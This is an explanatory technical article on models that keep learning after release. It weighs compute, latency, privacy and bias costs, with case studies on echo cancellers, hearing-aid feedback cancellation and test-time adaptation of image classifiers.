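# Adaptive and frozen machine-learning models after release: what updating costs in compute, latency, privacy and bias

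## What it means for a released model to keep learning

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer derives from examples. Spam filters, credit scores, speech recognisers and chat assistants all use such models. During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples, measures the error of its outputs with a formula called a loss function, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. During use, called inference, the model computes an output for a new input using its existing parameters. Inference by itself does not change the parameters, so a released model stays the same unless someone builds a way to update it.

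A frozen model keeps the same parameters for as long as it is in service. An adaptive model, or an adaptive system around a model, changes after release in response to the data it receives. Updates can happen as often as every sound sample, as in a telephone's echo canceller, or as rarely as every few months.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical software, defines a "locked" model in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. In a 2019 paper, the FDA noted that the AI-based medical software it had cleared typically contained only locked algorithms. The EU AI Act covers both locked and adaptive systems. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker* (2025), includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness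 after deployment". The Act also cites systems that keep learning after sale as a reason to require monitoring.

The FDA's definition combines two properties that don't always occur together. A chat assistant with fixed parameters usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Another may have fixed parameters but keep a growing file of notes, and its answers will change as the notes do. Here, "frozen" refers to the parameters.

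### Five arrangements

Developers who want a system to change have to decide where the change will sit and how often it will happen.

| Arrangement | What changes after release | Where the change sits | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Nowhere | Never |
| Scheduled retraining | The parameters, through a new version | On the developer's servers, then in the released product | From minutes to months |
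| Online learning | The parameters, in small steps | In the running model | With each new piece or small batch of data |
| Learning on the user's device | The parameters, or a small personal set of them | On the phone, hearing aid or sensor | When the device has data and power to spare |
| Fixed parameters with an updated memory | Stored notes, records or rules | In a file or database outside the model | After any task or conversation |

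A major advantage of a frozen model is that earlier test results still apply to it. After release, a model file accumulates a benchmark report, a safety review, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to that exact file. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main limit on learning in deployment is the loss of this certification, rather than computing time. The paper presents a way to update a model without altering the shipped file, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but any team whose customers test before they buy will recognise it.

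Scheduled retraining replaces one saved version of the model, called a snapshot, with the next. Retraining can follow a calendar, but *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) also lists falling accuracy, a drift alarm, a change in an upstream data system and a human decision as triggers. The developer can train on all past data or only on recent data. Each snapshot stays frozen until the next one replaces it, so the developer has time to test the new one first.

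In online learning, new data changes the model's parameters while it is serving requests, so nobody has evaluated the exact version that will answer the next request. To reduce the risk, engineers can limit the size of each update, monitor the error and keep an older copy to fall back on.

On a phone or a sensor, updating the model draws on the same battery as everything else. *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI* (Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) defines total cost as the cost of running the current configuration plus the cost of changing it, and counts an update as worthwhile only if its benefit covers both. Devices can also pool what they learn through federated learning. Each device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them.

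Most agents built on large language models use fixed parameters because continual updates are expensive and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). Its system keeps the model fixed and stores experience as skills in an external memory. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) took a similar approach with two language models, turning each episode's outcome or correction into a written rule that the model could look up later. Success rates rose as the rules accumulated and stayed flat without them. All three work for a company that sells memory systems, and the flat baseline was nearly guaranteed, since a system that stores nothing cannot improve.

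A memory avoids retraining but adds computation to each use, because the model has to reread the relevant notes every time. However, people can inspect a memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) observes that a single record is much harder to trace or delete once training has spread it across the weights than when it is in an external store. The Gradient Flow newsletter essay *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups with some kind of learning loop at the core of the business. It predicts that memories and revised instructions will spread well before routine weight updates, which need good answers on privacy, auditing and rollback.

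These arrangements can overlap. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes MemoryLLM, which keeps its main network frozen but rewrites a fixed-size pool of memory inside the model during use. MemoryLLM therefore belongs partly with online learning and partly with memory.

### Drift and staleness

The usual reason to update a model is drift, which happens when the world changes and no longer matches the training data. Suppose a clothes shop's model predicts whether a visitor will buy the item on the screen, based on the item and a few facts about the visitor. Far more people look at winter coats in November than in July, but a given visitor looking at a given coat is as likely to buy it as before. This change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), is called virtual drift or covariate shift, and it hurts a model that saw few coats in training. If the coat then goes out of fashion,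 the same visitor will probably not buy it. This change in the relation between the inputs and the correct output y, written P(y | X), is called real drift or concept drift.

Afdideh and colleagues point out that software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but repairing concept drift typically takes fresh labelled examples, which cost money. A shop, for example, has to wait to see who buys before it has those labels. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) also uses shops to illustrate drift that returns every year, as with winter coats and summer dresses, and drift in popular products that is so gradual it is hard to detect.

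Real and virtual drift can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses card fraud as an example of both, classifying holiday spending habits as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. The reverse seems at least as natural, since holidays change what ordinary purchases look like and a new tactic changes which purchases are fraudulent. A team that retrains on recent labelled data doesn't need to settle which is which.

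Pittorino and Roveri take the strong view that a fixed model on a device will eventually either exceed its time and energy limits or become unreliable, often while still assigning high confidence to its wrong answers. They expect these problems to occur in short periods, such as when light is low or a sensor is failing, which average accuracy hides. They concede that a frozen model may be good enough for a fixed factory inspection camera under stable lighting.

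Staleness refers both to the age of the data behind the model version in use and to the accuracy lost because the world has drifted since that data was collected. If a developer retrains every T hours and needs L hours to train, test and release each version, the newest data in the live model is between L and L + T hours old, and L + T/2 on average. For example, nightly retraining with an L of six hours gives data between 6 and 30 hours old. Shortening T does not reduce L, and the best T depends on how fast the inputs drift, which companies that recommend videos and advertisements have measured closely.

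### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating can also make a model worse. *CapTrack* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the degradation of previously acquired knowledge during training on new data, and traces research on it back to 1989. It happens because the same parameters serve many abilities. Training on new examples changes those parameters to reduce the error on those examples, and the loss function doesn't penalize damage to abilities that the new data does not exercise.

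The amount a model forgets varies considerably between studies. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier results, including a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, after continual fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and a drop of about 2% in another study that combined two kinds of fine-tuning in sequence. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) followed two models through successive rounds of fine-tuning. Knowledge of the new domains rose in both, while reasoning and reading comprehension fell. Testing only the new domains would have missed these losses, and *CapTrack* finds that most earlier work tested only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in practice.

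Some of the loss may be recoverable. One study in the same table concludes that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it has been given and does not erase the ability, though the user still gets a wrong answer. The known remedies are to penalise large changes to the parameters, to mix old examples in with the new, or to set aside separate parts of the network for new material. Retraining on the full history also helps, but it takes the full amount of compute. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists lifelong memory without full retraining as a central open problem in the design of large models.

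### What updating costs

Of the burdens of updating a model, compute is the easiest to quantify. To answer, a network runs once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. To learn, it must also run a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the compute of the forward pass for each token, the word fragment that language models process. Learning from a token therefore takes about three times as much compute as reading it, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio. The Epoch essay compares an early figure for OpenAI's output, 36 trillion tokens a year, with a training run of about 10 trillion tokens. On those figures, training once on a year's output would have taken more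 than three times the compute of the original run. Testing each new version takes additional compute.

Delay can mean the time a user waits for an answer or the time before new data affects the answers, and reducing one can increase the other. Engineers often judge the first by tail latency, or P99, the response time that 99% of requests stay under. A system that learns before it replies has up-to-date parameters but responds slowly. Moving the learning to a separate machine makes responses fast again, but new data then takes longer to affect them.

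Bias also has two meanings. In statistics it is a systematic error, the gap between an estimate's average value and the truth. In law and everyday speech it is the unequal treatment of groups. The FDA's glossary covers both in one entry. A risk score that reads five points too high for everybody is statistically biased but treats all groups alike. A score that reads five points too high for one group and five too low for another of equal size has an average error of zero but is unfair to both. Updating a model can increase or reduce either kind of bias. In the model-growth experiment, the ordinary model became more neutral on a bias test with each round of fine-tuning, while the other model stayed at a bias ratio of about 60%. The harder cases are feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect the data it later learns from, as when police patrols record crime mostly where a forecast has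 sent them.

Users can also deliberately corrupt a model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says such data poisoning is difficult in the real world because an attacker needs control over the training process. Learning from use gives the public some of that control. NIST's examples are three systems that kept updating on data from outsiders: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from Twitter users in 2016 and went offline in under a day; Google's Gmail spam filter, which attackers tried to retrain with millions of emails; and the VirusTotal malware service.

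### Whose data a model exposes

A frozen model can leak information only about the people in its original training data. The operator may log a later user's messages, and the log may leak, but the model holds nothing about her. A model that learns from use also holds traces of its later users, and every update adds more. If one of them asks for deletion, the thorough remedy is to retrain without her data, either from scratch or from a version saved before the model saw it.

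The basic test for traces of training data in a model is membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. In NIST's example, knowing that a person took part in a medical study of patients with a rare disease reveals the diagnosis. Training aims to lower a model's error on its training examples, so the simplest attack guesses that a record was among them if the model's error on it falls below a threshold. A stronger attack, LiRA, trains comparison models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

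Membership inference attacks have had modest success against large language models so far. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the LiRA attack on models of up to a billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This average can hide a few badly exposed people. The models were also trained on billions of words, whereas an update on a few users' recent messages gives each message far more weight.

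Differential privacy puts a mathematical ceiling on these attacks. Let M be a training procedure with deliberate randomness in it, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests keeping δ to a millionth or less. The number ε is called the privacy budget. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who starts at even odds on whether someone is in the data can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 52%. In practice, ε is often larger. The 2020 US Census release used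 ε = 19.61, which allows one person's data to make an outcome more than 300 million times as likely. NIST attributes such large values to the accuracy lost under stricter settings, and adds that the worst-case analysis often overstates the real leak.

The differential privacy guarantee comes from random noise. Publishing a count privately means adding noise with a typical size of about 1.4/ε. The usual method for training a model privately caps each example's influence on each parameter update, then adds noise to the update.

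Privacy loss adds up when one person's data is used repeatedly. Steinke gives the example of an employer who sees a regularly updated count of staff receiving cancer treatment. Each count looks harmless, but if it rises on the day a new colleague starts, the employer learns something about that colleague. Under the basic composition rule, if k releases are independent and each is ε-private, their likelihood ratios multiply to at most e^(kε), so the total privacy budget is kε.

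Privacy loss adds up quickly for a model that learns every day. Under the basic rule, which sums the ε of each update, daily updates at ε = 0.1 on the same person's data total 36.5 in a year. A sharper theorem, which accepts a one-in-a-million δ, lowers the total to about 14, still far too high to guarantee much privacy. Updates that each draw on different people do not accumulate in this way, but a product's regular users are the same people day after day. Holding the yearly total to ε = 1 under the basic rule would require noise with a standard deviation of about 516 on each daily count, compared with 1.4 for a single release. That noise barely affects a count in the millions but overwhelms a count of forty patients with a rare condition, so strict privacy can reduce accuracy most for small groups.

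## Echo cancellers and hearing aids that adjust on every sound sample

When someone takes a call on a speakerphone, the caller's voice leaves the loudspeaker, bounces around the room and enters the microphone. Unless the phone removes this echo, callers hear their own words a moment later. An echo canceller predicts the echo from the loudspeaker signal, which the phone already has, and subtracts the prediction from the microphone signal. The prediction comes from an adaptive filter, one of the simplest learning systems. The filter is a list of weights that the device corrects after every sound sample, often 16,000 times a second. Hearing aids use the same kind of filter to prevent whistling, but in a hearing aid the filter's output affects the sound it learns from.

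### A fixed filter and one that learns

At any instant the microphone signal is

y = f·x + s

The list x holds the most recent loudspeaker samples, and the echo path f lists how strongly each one reaches the microphone. The echo is the product f·x, which multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. Everything else the microphone picks up is s, including the voice that the phone should transmit, so the microphone signal is y = f·x + s. The filter has its own list of weights, w, and the device sends on e = y − w·x. When w equals f, the echo disappears and only s remains.

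An engineer could measure f once with a test noise and store it. This fixed filter works until somebody moves the phone or opens a door. If the new echo path is as strong as the old one but otherwise unlike it, subtracting the outdated prediction adds a second echo of equal power, so the caller gets twice as much echo power as with no canceller.

The least-mean-squares rule (LMS) keeps correcting the weights instead:

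w ← w + μ·e·x

If the leftover signal e tends to have the same sign as a past loudspeaker sample, part of that sample is still getting through, and the rule raises that sample's weight. The step size μ sets how large each correction is. *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter* describes the mean squared error as a bowl-shaped function of the weights with a single minimum, so the rule cannot get stuck at a worse one.

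A more popular version divides each step by the energy of x, so that loud speech does not cause bigger corrections than quiet speech: w ← w + μ₀·e·x / ‖x‖². According to *Neural Kalman Filters for Acoustic Echo Cancellation* (Seidel, Enzner and colleagues, 2025), this normalised rule is stable for μ₀ between 0 and 2 and learns fastest at 1.

The idea predates digital telephones. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) described Adaline, a machine that classified patterns set on a four-by-four grid of switches. To train it, the operator set a pattern, read the error off a meter and adjusted 17 knobs, one for each switch and one for a threshold, so that each removed a seventeenth of the error. All 17 inputs were +1 or −1, so the energy of x was always 17, and the operator was applying the normalised rule by hand with μ₀ = 1.

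For a filter with 64 weights, which covers 4 milliseconds of sound, learning roughly doubles the arithmetic:

| Method | Multiplications per sample | Multiplications per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | 64 | 1.0 million |
| Least mean squares | 129 | 2.1 million |
| Recursive least squares | on the order of 64² = 4,096 | on the order of 66 million |

The 129 multiplications are 64 for the prediction, one for μ·e, and 64 to multiply μ·e by each sample. Normalising adds one or two multiplications and a division. The increase is smaller than the threefold increase in deep networks because, with a single layer of weights, the error doesn't have to be sent back through other layers.

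Recursive least squares also keeps a 64-by-64 table of how the loudspeaker samples relate to one another, and uses it to correct every update. This helps because speech has most of its energy at low frequencies, so LMS is slow to learn the path's response at high frequencies. Recursive least squares learns both quickly, but the number of multiplications grows with the square of the filter length. A room echo lasts longer than a hearing aid's feedback and might need 900 weights, which would take about 29 million multiplications a second with LMS and 13 billion with recursive least squares.

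### Why a fast learner is less accurate

Once w is close to f, the error e consists mostly of s, the sound that the filter should leave alone. The rule still multiplies it by μ and x and adds the result to the weights, so they jitter around f and let some echo through. Widrow and Hoff called the resulting loss misadjustment, the extra mean squared error as a fraction of the error of the best fixed filter. For small μ it is about

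M ≈ μ·tr(R)/2

R is the table of average products between pairs of loudspeaker samples. The sum of its diagonal, tr(R), equals the number of weights times the average power of the loudspeaker signal. With 64 weights and a power of 1, M is about 32μ. Feuer and Weinstein, in *Convergence Analysis of LMS Filters with Uncorrelated Gaussian Data*, derived the exact steady error for such data and the conditions under which the rule converges.

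The same μ also sets the speed. If the loudspeaker plays white noise of power 1, the average gap between w and f shrinks by a fraction μ with each sample, so it takes about 1/μ samples to fall to 37% of its starting size. This takes 20 milliseconds with μ = 1/320, which gives a misadjustment of 10%, and 200 milliseconds with μ = 1/3,200, which gives 1%. Widrow and Hoff also noted that slower adaptation is more precise. Misadjustment multiplied by the number of samples needed is always 32, half the number of weights, so a longer filter has to be slower or less accurate.

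A moving echo path adds a second error, because the weights lag behind it. Suppose the path wanders at random, with its squared movement averaging q per sample, and let σ² be the power of s. The total extra error is then about

½ · (μ·tr(R)·σ² + q/μ)

The first term is jitter, which grows with μ, and the second is lag, which shrinks as μ grows. The total is smallest at μ = √(q / (tr(R)·σ²)). If the path never moves, q is zero and the best step size is zero, which freezes the filter. Continued learning helps more when the path moves faster relative to the noise.

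### When both people talk at once

In a phone call, σ² can jump a thousandfold when the person in the room starts talking, a situation engineers call double talk, because a voice 30 decibels (dB) above the background noise has 1,000 times the noise's power. Extra error from jitter rises in proportion. At the setting with 10% misadjustment, the leftover echo climbs towards a tenth of the power of the person's voice within tens of milliseconds.

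To protect the filter, echo cancellers usually stop updating while the person at the microphone is speaking. A simple detector from telephone networks halts the updates when the microphone signal exceeds about half the loudest recent sample from the far end, since an echo in a phone line normally comes back weaker than that. The filter keeps cancelling echo with its last good weights and resumes updating when the person stops speaking.

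Freezing the filter also carries a risk. Seidel and colleagues point out that a sudden rise in the error can mean either that someone has started to speak or that the echo path has changed. The filter should take a smaller step in the first case and a larger one in the second. If the person talks while carrying the phone across the room, the filter stops adapting just as its weights go out of date.

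The Kalman filter replaces the on-off switch with a step size that changes continuously. For a single weight, the step that multiplies the error is

p·x / (p·x² + σ²)

where p is the current uncertainty about the echo path. When p is large, the formula reduces to 1/x, a full correction as in Adaline. When someone speaks and σ² is large, it falls towards zero and the filter almost freezes. But the device has to estimate both p and σ² from the same signals, so telling speech from a changed path remains hard.

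### The closed loop in a hearing aid

A hearing aid's loudspeaker sits close to its microphones, so some of the amplified sound leaks back into them. If the leaked sound is as strong after amplification as when it first left the loudspeaker, it builds up on every trip round the loop and the wearer hears a howl. The feedback canceller works like an echo canceller, but f now describes the leak from the loudspeaker to the microphone.

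During a call, the loudspeaker plays the voice of someone elsewhere, which is unrelated to the sounds in the room, whereas a hearing aid's loudspeaker plays the incoming sound, amplified and a few milliseconds late.

To see why this matters, write E[·] for a long-run average. The LMS rule stops moving the weights, on average, when E[x·e] = 0. Substituting e = s + (f − w)·x gives

E[x·s] + R·(f − w) = 0

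and therefore

w = f + R⁻¹·E[x·s]

In a call, E[x·s] is zero and the weights settle at f. In a hearing aid it is not zero, because most speech and music resembles itself a few milliseconds earlier, so the weights settle away from f. The step size does not appear in the formula, so learning more slowly doesn't remove this bias. In *Feedback Cancellation in Hearing Aids*, Spriet, Moonen and Proudler cite a 2000 analysis by Siqueira and Alwan for this result. The filter learns from data that its own output has shaped, as do police patrol forecasts retrained on the crimes that patrols recorded.

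Suppose a canceller has one weight, the hearing aid amplifies tenfold, and the incoming sound has a correlation of 0.3 with itself one processing delay earlier. If P is the power of the incoming sound, R is about 100P and E[x·s] is about 3P, so the weight is off by 0.03. The canceller multiplies this error by a loudspeaker signal ten times as large as the incoming sound, so it wrongly subtracts about 30% of the earlier sound from the present one. At a gain of 100, the error is only 0.003, but the loudspeaker signal is 100 times as large as the incoming sound, so the canceller still subtracts about 30%.

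A steady note is the worst case, because its past predicts it perfectly and a filter with several weights can cancel almost all of it. *Improved prediction error filters for adaptive feedback cancellation in hearing aids* (Ngo, van Waterschoot and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in general, the filter distorts the wanted sound by removing part of it along with the feedback. *Hearing Aids* (Moore, 2026), a review based partly on the author's own experience as a wearer, reports that the artefacts are usually brief and hardly noticeable with speech but can be more marked with music. They include short whistles when the acoustic conditions change.

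### Reducing the bias

Most modern hearing aids combine a frozen filter with an adaptive one. According to Moore, the audiologist measures the feedback path when fitting the device, and the frozen filter cancels that path from then on. The adaptive filter handles changes, such as a nearby wall or a telephone held to the ear. The fixed measurement avoids the bias because its test signal is unrelated to the sounds in the room. Because the adaptive filter learns only the changes, designers can limit how far its weights move.

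Some older designs updated only when the device detected howling or when the incoming sound was quiet. Spriet and colleagues object that such a system reacts only after feedback starts, so the wearer may hear the feedback before the system responds. A milder restriction is to learn continuously but more slowly. This averages over many syllables and notes, so one held note doesn't change the weights much, but it doesn't remove the long-run bias and takes longer to respond when the wearer picks up a phone.

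Other remedies weaken the link between x and s. A longer delay helps, since sounds resemble their distant past less than their recent past. It also helps to add a little noise, distort the signal slightly or shift its frequency, which Moore says manufacturers sometimes do. All of these change what the wearer hears, and Ngo and colleagues call the trade-off with sound quality unavoidable. Delay is a problem in open fittings, where sound also enters directly through a vent in the earpiece. The direct and delayed sounds reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others, which changes the tone of what the wearer hears.

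The prediction-error method avoids altering the sound. It removes the predictable part of the signals only in the copies used for learning:

1. Fit a model that predicts each sample of the incoming sound from the samples just before it, and refit it every 20 milliseconds or so, because speech changes.
2. Use that model to subtract the predictable part from copies of the microphone and loudspeaker signals.
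3. Update the feedback weights using these copies, whose remaining parts are close to random and so barely correlated with each other.
4. Apply the new weights to the original signals.

The device has to estimate the feedback path and the sound model together from one loop, which is difficult. Spriet and colleagues proved that the two estimates have a unique correct answer if, among other conditions, the hearing aid's delay is at least as long as the filter that models the sound. In their simulation, the method did nearly as well as a version given the true sound model, and clearly better than plain continuous adaptation. The conditions were favourable, since the simulation used steady speech-shaped noise and filters of exactly the right length.

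Real vowels are harder because the voice produces them as regular pulses, which a short-range predictor doesn't remove. Ngo and colleagues added a model of the voice's pitch and harmonics, and in simulations the best versions allowed up to 5 to 7 dB more gain before howling. Spriet, Proudler and colleagues (2005) had developed the basic method in *Adaptive feedback cancellation in hearing aids with linear prediction* because ordinary adaptation is heavily biased whenever some frequencies dominate the incoming sound. Gil-Cacho, van Waterschoot and colleagues explain in *Transform Domain Prediction Error Method for Improved Acoustic Echo and Feedback Cancellation* that the same method also protects echo cancellers against double talk.

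### Pretrained networks against adaptive filters

Another way to follow a changing path is to train a neural network on thousands of recorded or simulated paths and then freeze its parameters. In use, the network reads the current loudspeaker and microphone signals and outputs new filter weights many times a second. Seidel and colleagues treat this design and the adaptive filter as closely related, since an adaptive filter's weights play the same role as the internal state that a recurrent network carries from one moment to the next.

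*In-the-Loop Training of Deep Feedback Cancellation for Hearing Aids* (Voit and Doclo, 2026) compared five cancellers on 616 feedback paths measured on real devices. The tests used 64 weights, a 10-millisecond hearing-aid delay and speech as the incoming sound. Each lasted 15 seconds, and the path changed abruptly halfway through. The table gives the gain around the loop at its worst frequency, in dB, with the canceller running, and the column headings give the loop gain without a canceller. At 0 dB a sound returns as strong as it left, so lower is better and positive numbers risk howling.

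| Canceller | What changes in use | −5 to 0 dB | 10 to 15 dB | Average of four ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised LMS | Filter weights | −3.0 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Normalised LMS with prediction-error method | Filter weights and sound model | −6.0 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Adaptive filter with a network setting its step size | Filter weights | −6.9 | 1.1 | −3.2 |
| Network trained on stable loops only | Filter computed by frozen network | −12.2 | 4.1 | −2.1 |
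| Network trained on stable and unstable loops | Filter computed by frozen network | −9.9 | −0.7 | −4.6 |

The network trained only on stable loops performed best in easy conditions and worst in hard ones, where it did worse than the plain LMS filter. Its training had included no loop gains above 0 dB. Voit and Doclo fixed this by running the canceller inside the training loop, with gains up to 16 dB, so that the network trained on the howling caused by its own errors. This made results 2.3 dB worse in the easiest conditions but kept the average below zero in the hardest.

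The averages also don't show that, at the highest gains, the adaptive prediction-error filter eventually reached the lowest loop gain of all five, though it recovered slowly after the path changed. A wearer who sits still for ten minutes would benefit from that accuracy, while one who keeps moving a phone to and from the ear would do better with the network. The test used only one fixed step size for each of the two LMS filters, and different values would have shifted their balance between speed and accuracy.

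The networks need far more arithmetic than the LMS filter, which takes 2 million multiplications a second. Voit and Doclo's network includes a recurrent layer of 256 units and runs about 254 times a second. In the standard design, the connections within that layer alone take 4 × 256² (about 262,000) multiplications per run, or 67 million a second.

The two designs also differ in whose data they hold. An adaptive filter's weights describe an ear or a room and, through the bias term, carry a faint trace of recent sound, but later updates soon overwrite them. The frozen network can hold traces only of its training recordings, which here were mostly measured or simulated feedback paths and speech by 80 speakers from a public collection.

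To cancel phone echoes, Seidel and colleagues trained four hybrids of neural networks and Kalman filters on the same data and tested them against an ordinary Kalman filter, using recorded rooms and abrupt changes in the echo path. The ordinary filter needed by far the least compute but recovered slowly. Double talk, when both callers speak at once, was only part of the reason, because updating the filter using the echo alone improved it but still left it worse than hybrids on almost every measure. A fully trained network with no adaptive filter clearly outperformed two of the hybrids overall while using less compute.

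Stronger echo removal sometimes damaged the voice of the person speaking into the phone. In informal listening to 106 recordings, the ordinary Kalman filter preserved that voice well but left clearly too much echo, especially after the echo path changed or when the loudspeaker distorted the sound. One of the most aggressive hybrids made the voice choppy.

Delay also limits the choice of method. Seidel and colleagues gave every system a delay of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, which is tolerable in a phone call but more than three times the total delay of Voit and Doclo's simulated hearing aid. LMS adds no delay, because it predicts the echo from samples that the loudspeaker has already played. A network that only computes filter weights can also run without delaying the sound, whereas one that outputs cleaned-up sound has to collect a block of samples first.

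Developers of small devices often keep a conventional filter and add a network after it. *EchoFree* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear filter to remove most of the echo and a network with 278,000 parameters to remove the rest, at about 30 million multiply-and-add operations a second. Its reported results are comparable to those of a leading lightweight neural canceller. *E2E-AEC* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) removes the linear filter and trains one network to do the whole job on live sound, but it initialises that network from a model trained with a linear filter in place.

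## Image, brain-signal and factory models facing changed conditions

An echo canceller can measure its own error at every sound sample. Most models get no such signal in use, so if a roadside camera mistakes a bus in fog for a lorry, nothing corrects it. Correct answers, called labels, are slow and costly to collect. Researchers have adapted image classifiers with no labels and brain-signal decoders with a few dozen. At Bosch, the German engineering company, maintenance models learn from each new product's data.

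### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from the inputs alone. Researchers usually test it on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50 is 76.1% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 18% accurate on ImageNet-C, which consists of the same photographs with added noise, blur, snow and similar damage. This drift is purely in the inputs, since the damage doesn't change which class a photograph belongs to.

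Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which many later ones build. It works on the network's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network on a steady scale. For each internal signal x, such a layer computes

x′ = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Tent freezes everything else and proceeds as follows:

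1. Discard the values of μ and σ stored during training.
2. Take a batch of 64 images, compute μ and σ afresh from that batch in each layer, and output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p·log p, summed over the classes. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one class has all the probability.
4. Run a backward pass to find how each γ and β affects the entropy, and move them slightly in the direction that lowers it.
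5. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

The scales and shifts (γ and β) that Tent updates make up less than 1% of the parameters. Wang and colleagues showed that confident predictions are more often correct and that heavier damage to the images raises the entropy, so entropy can substitute for the missing error signal. Over all five levels of damage in ImageNet-C, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing only μ and σ and 50.2% for a network trained on noise designed to be difficult.

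Tent failed when the frozen model was too inaccurate. A classifier trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of house numbers in street photographs, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. A method that also used the original training images reduced the error to 38.7%, but a deployed device seldom has those images.

### Collapse and resets

The formula for entropy does not contain the correct answer. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and let z be the log-odds of "cat", so that the model gives "cat" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then

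dH/dz = −z·p·(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes z further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. If the model gives a photograph of a dog a 60% chance of being a cat, the update pushes it towards "cat". Tent improves accuracy while correct predictions outweigh wrong ones, but each wrong update also changes the γ and β used for the next batch. A model that assigns every image to one class with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy. Smaller steps, which make an echo canceller slower but more accurate, would probably only delay this outcome, because the problem is the direction of the step.

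Wang and colleagues recognized this danger for a single image, where the trivial solution is to give all the probability to the most likely class. To guard against it, they made the images in a batch share one set of scales and shifts. The method then can't solve each image separately, but predictions for a whole batch can still drift to the same wrong answer.

Early tests mostly missed the problem because researchers restored the original weights before each new kind of damage. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, instead ran each method over 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage faded smoothly into another, ten times the length of the previous standard test. They held the difficulty constant, so that any fall in accuracy came from the method. In 27 runs at three levels of difficulty, they obtained these average accuracies with ResNet-50:

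| Method | What carries over between batches | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Fresh μ and σ only | Nothing | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | γ and β | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive images) | γ and β | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | γ and β | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
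| RDumb (ETA with a reset every 1,000 batches) | γ and β, until the next reset | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, so Tent and ETA were close to useless on the harder runs. Seven published methods fell below the frozen model in at least one setting, including some designed to resist collapse. EATA did not collapse with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, it scored 38.5% on the medium runs, below both the frozen model (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%).

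Resetting loses little accuracy because the model adapts quickly. ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declines slowly. A reset every 1,000 batches lowers accuracy somewhat while the model relearns, but it removes the accumulated error before it grows. In the tuning experiment, accuracy was nearly the same with resets every 1,000 batches (46.7%) and every 2,000 (46.4%), but fell to 42.1% with resets every 125.

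A schedule also avoids having to detect the collapse, which is difficult without labels. Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation makes the adapted weights grow steadily, but the growth becomes explosive only after accuracy has fallen, too late to serve as a warning.

Two results favour methods even simpler than RDumb. Recomputing μ and σ for each batch, which carries nothing over between batches and so cannot let errors build up, delivered about half of RDumb's gain over the frozen model on the medium runs. With one transformer network on the hardest runs, RDumb scored lower than the frozen model despite its resets, at 8.0% against 9.3%.

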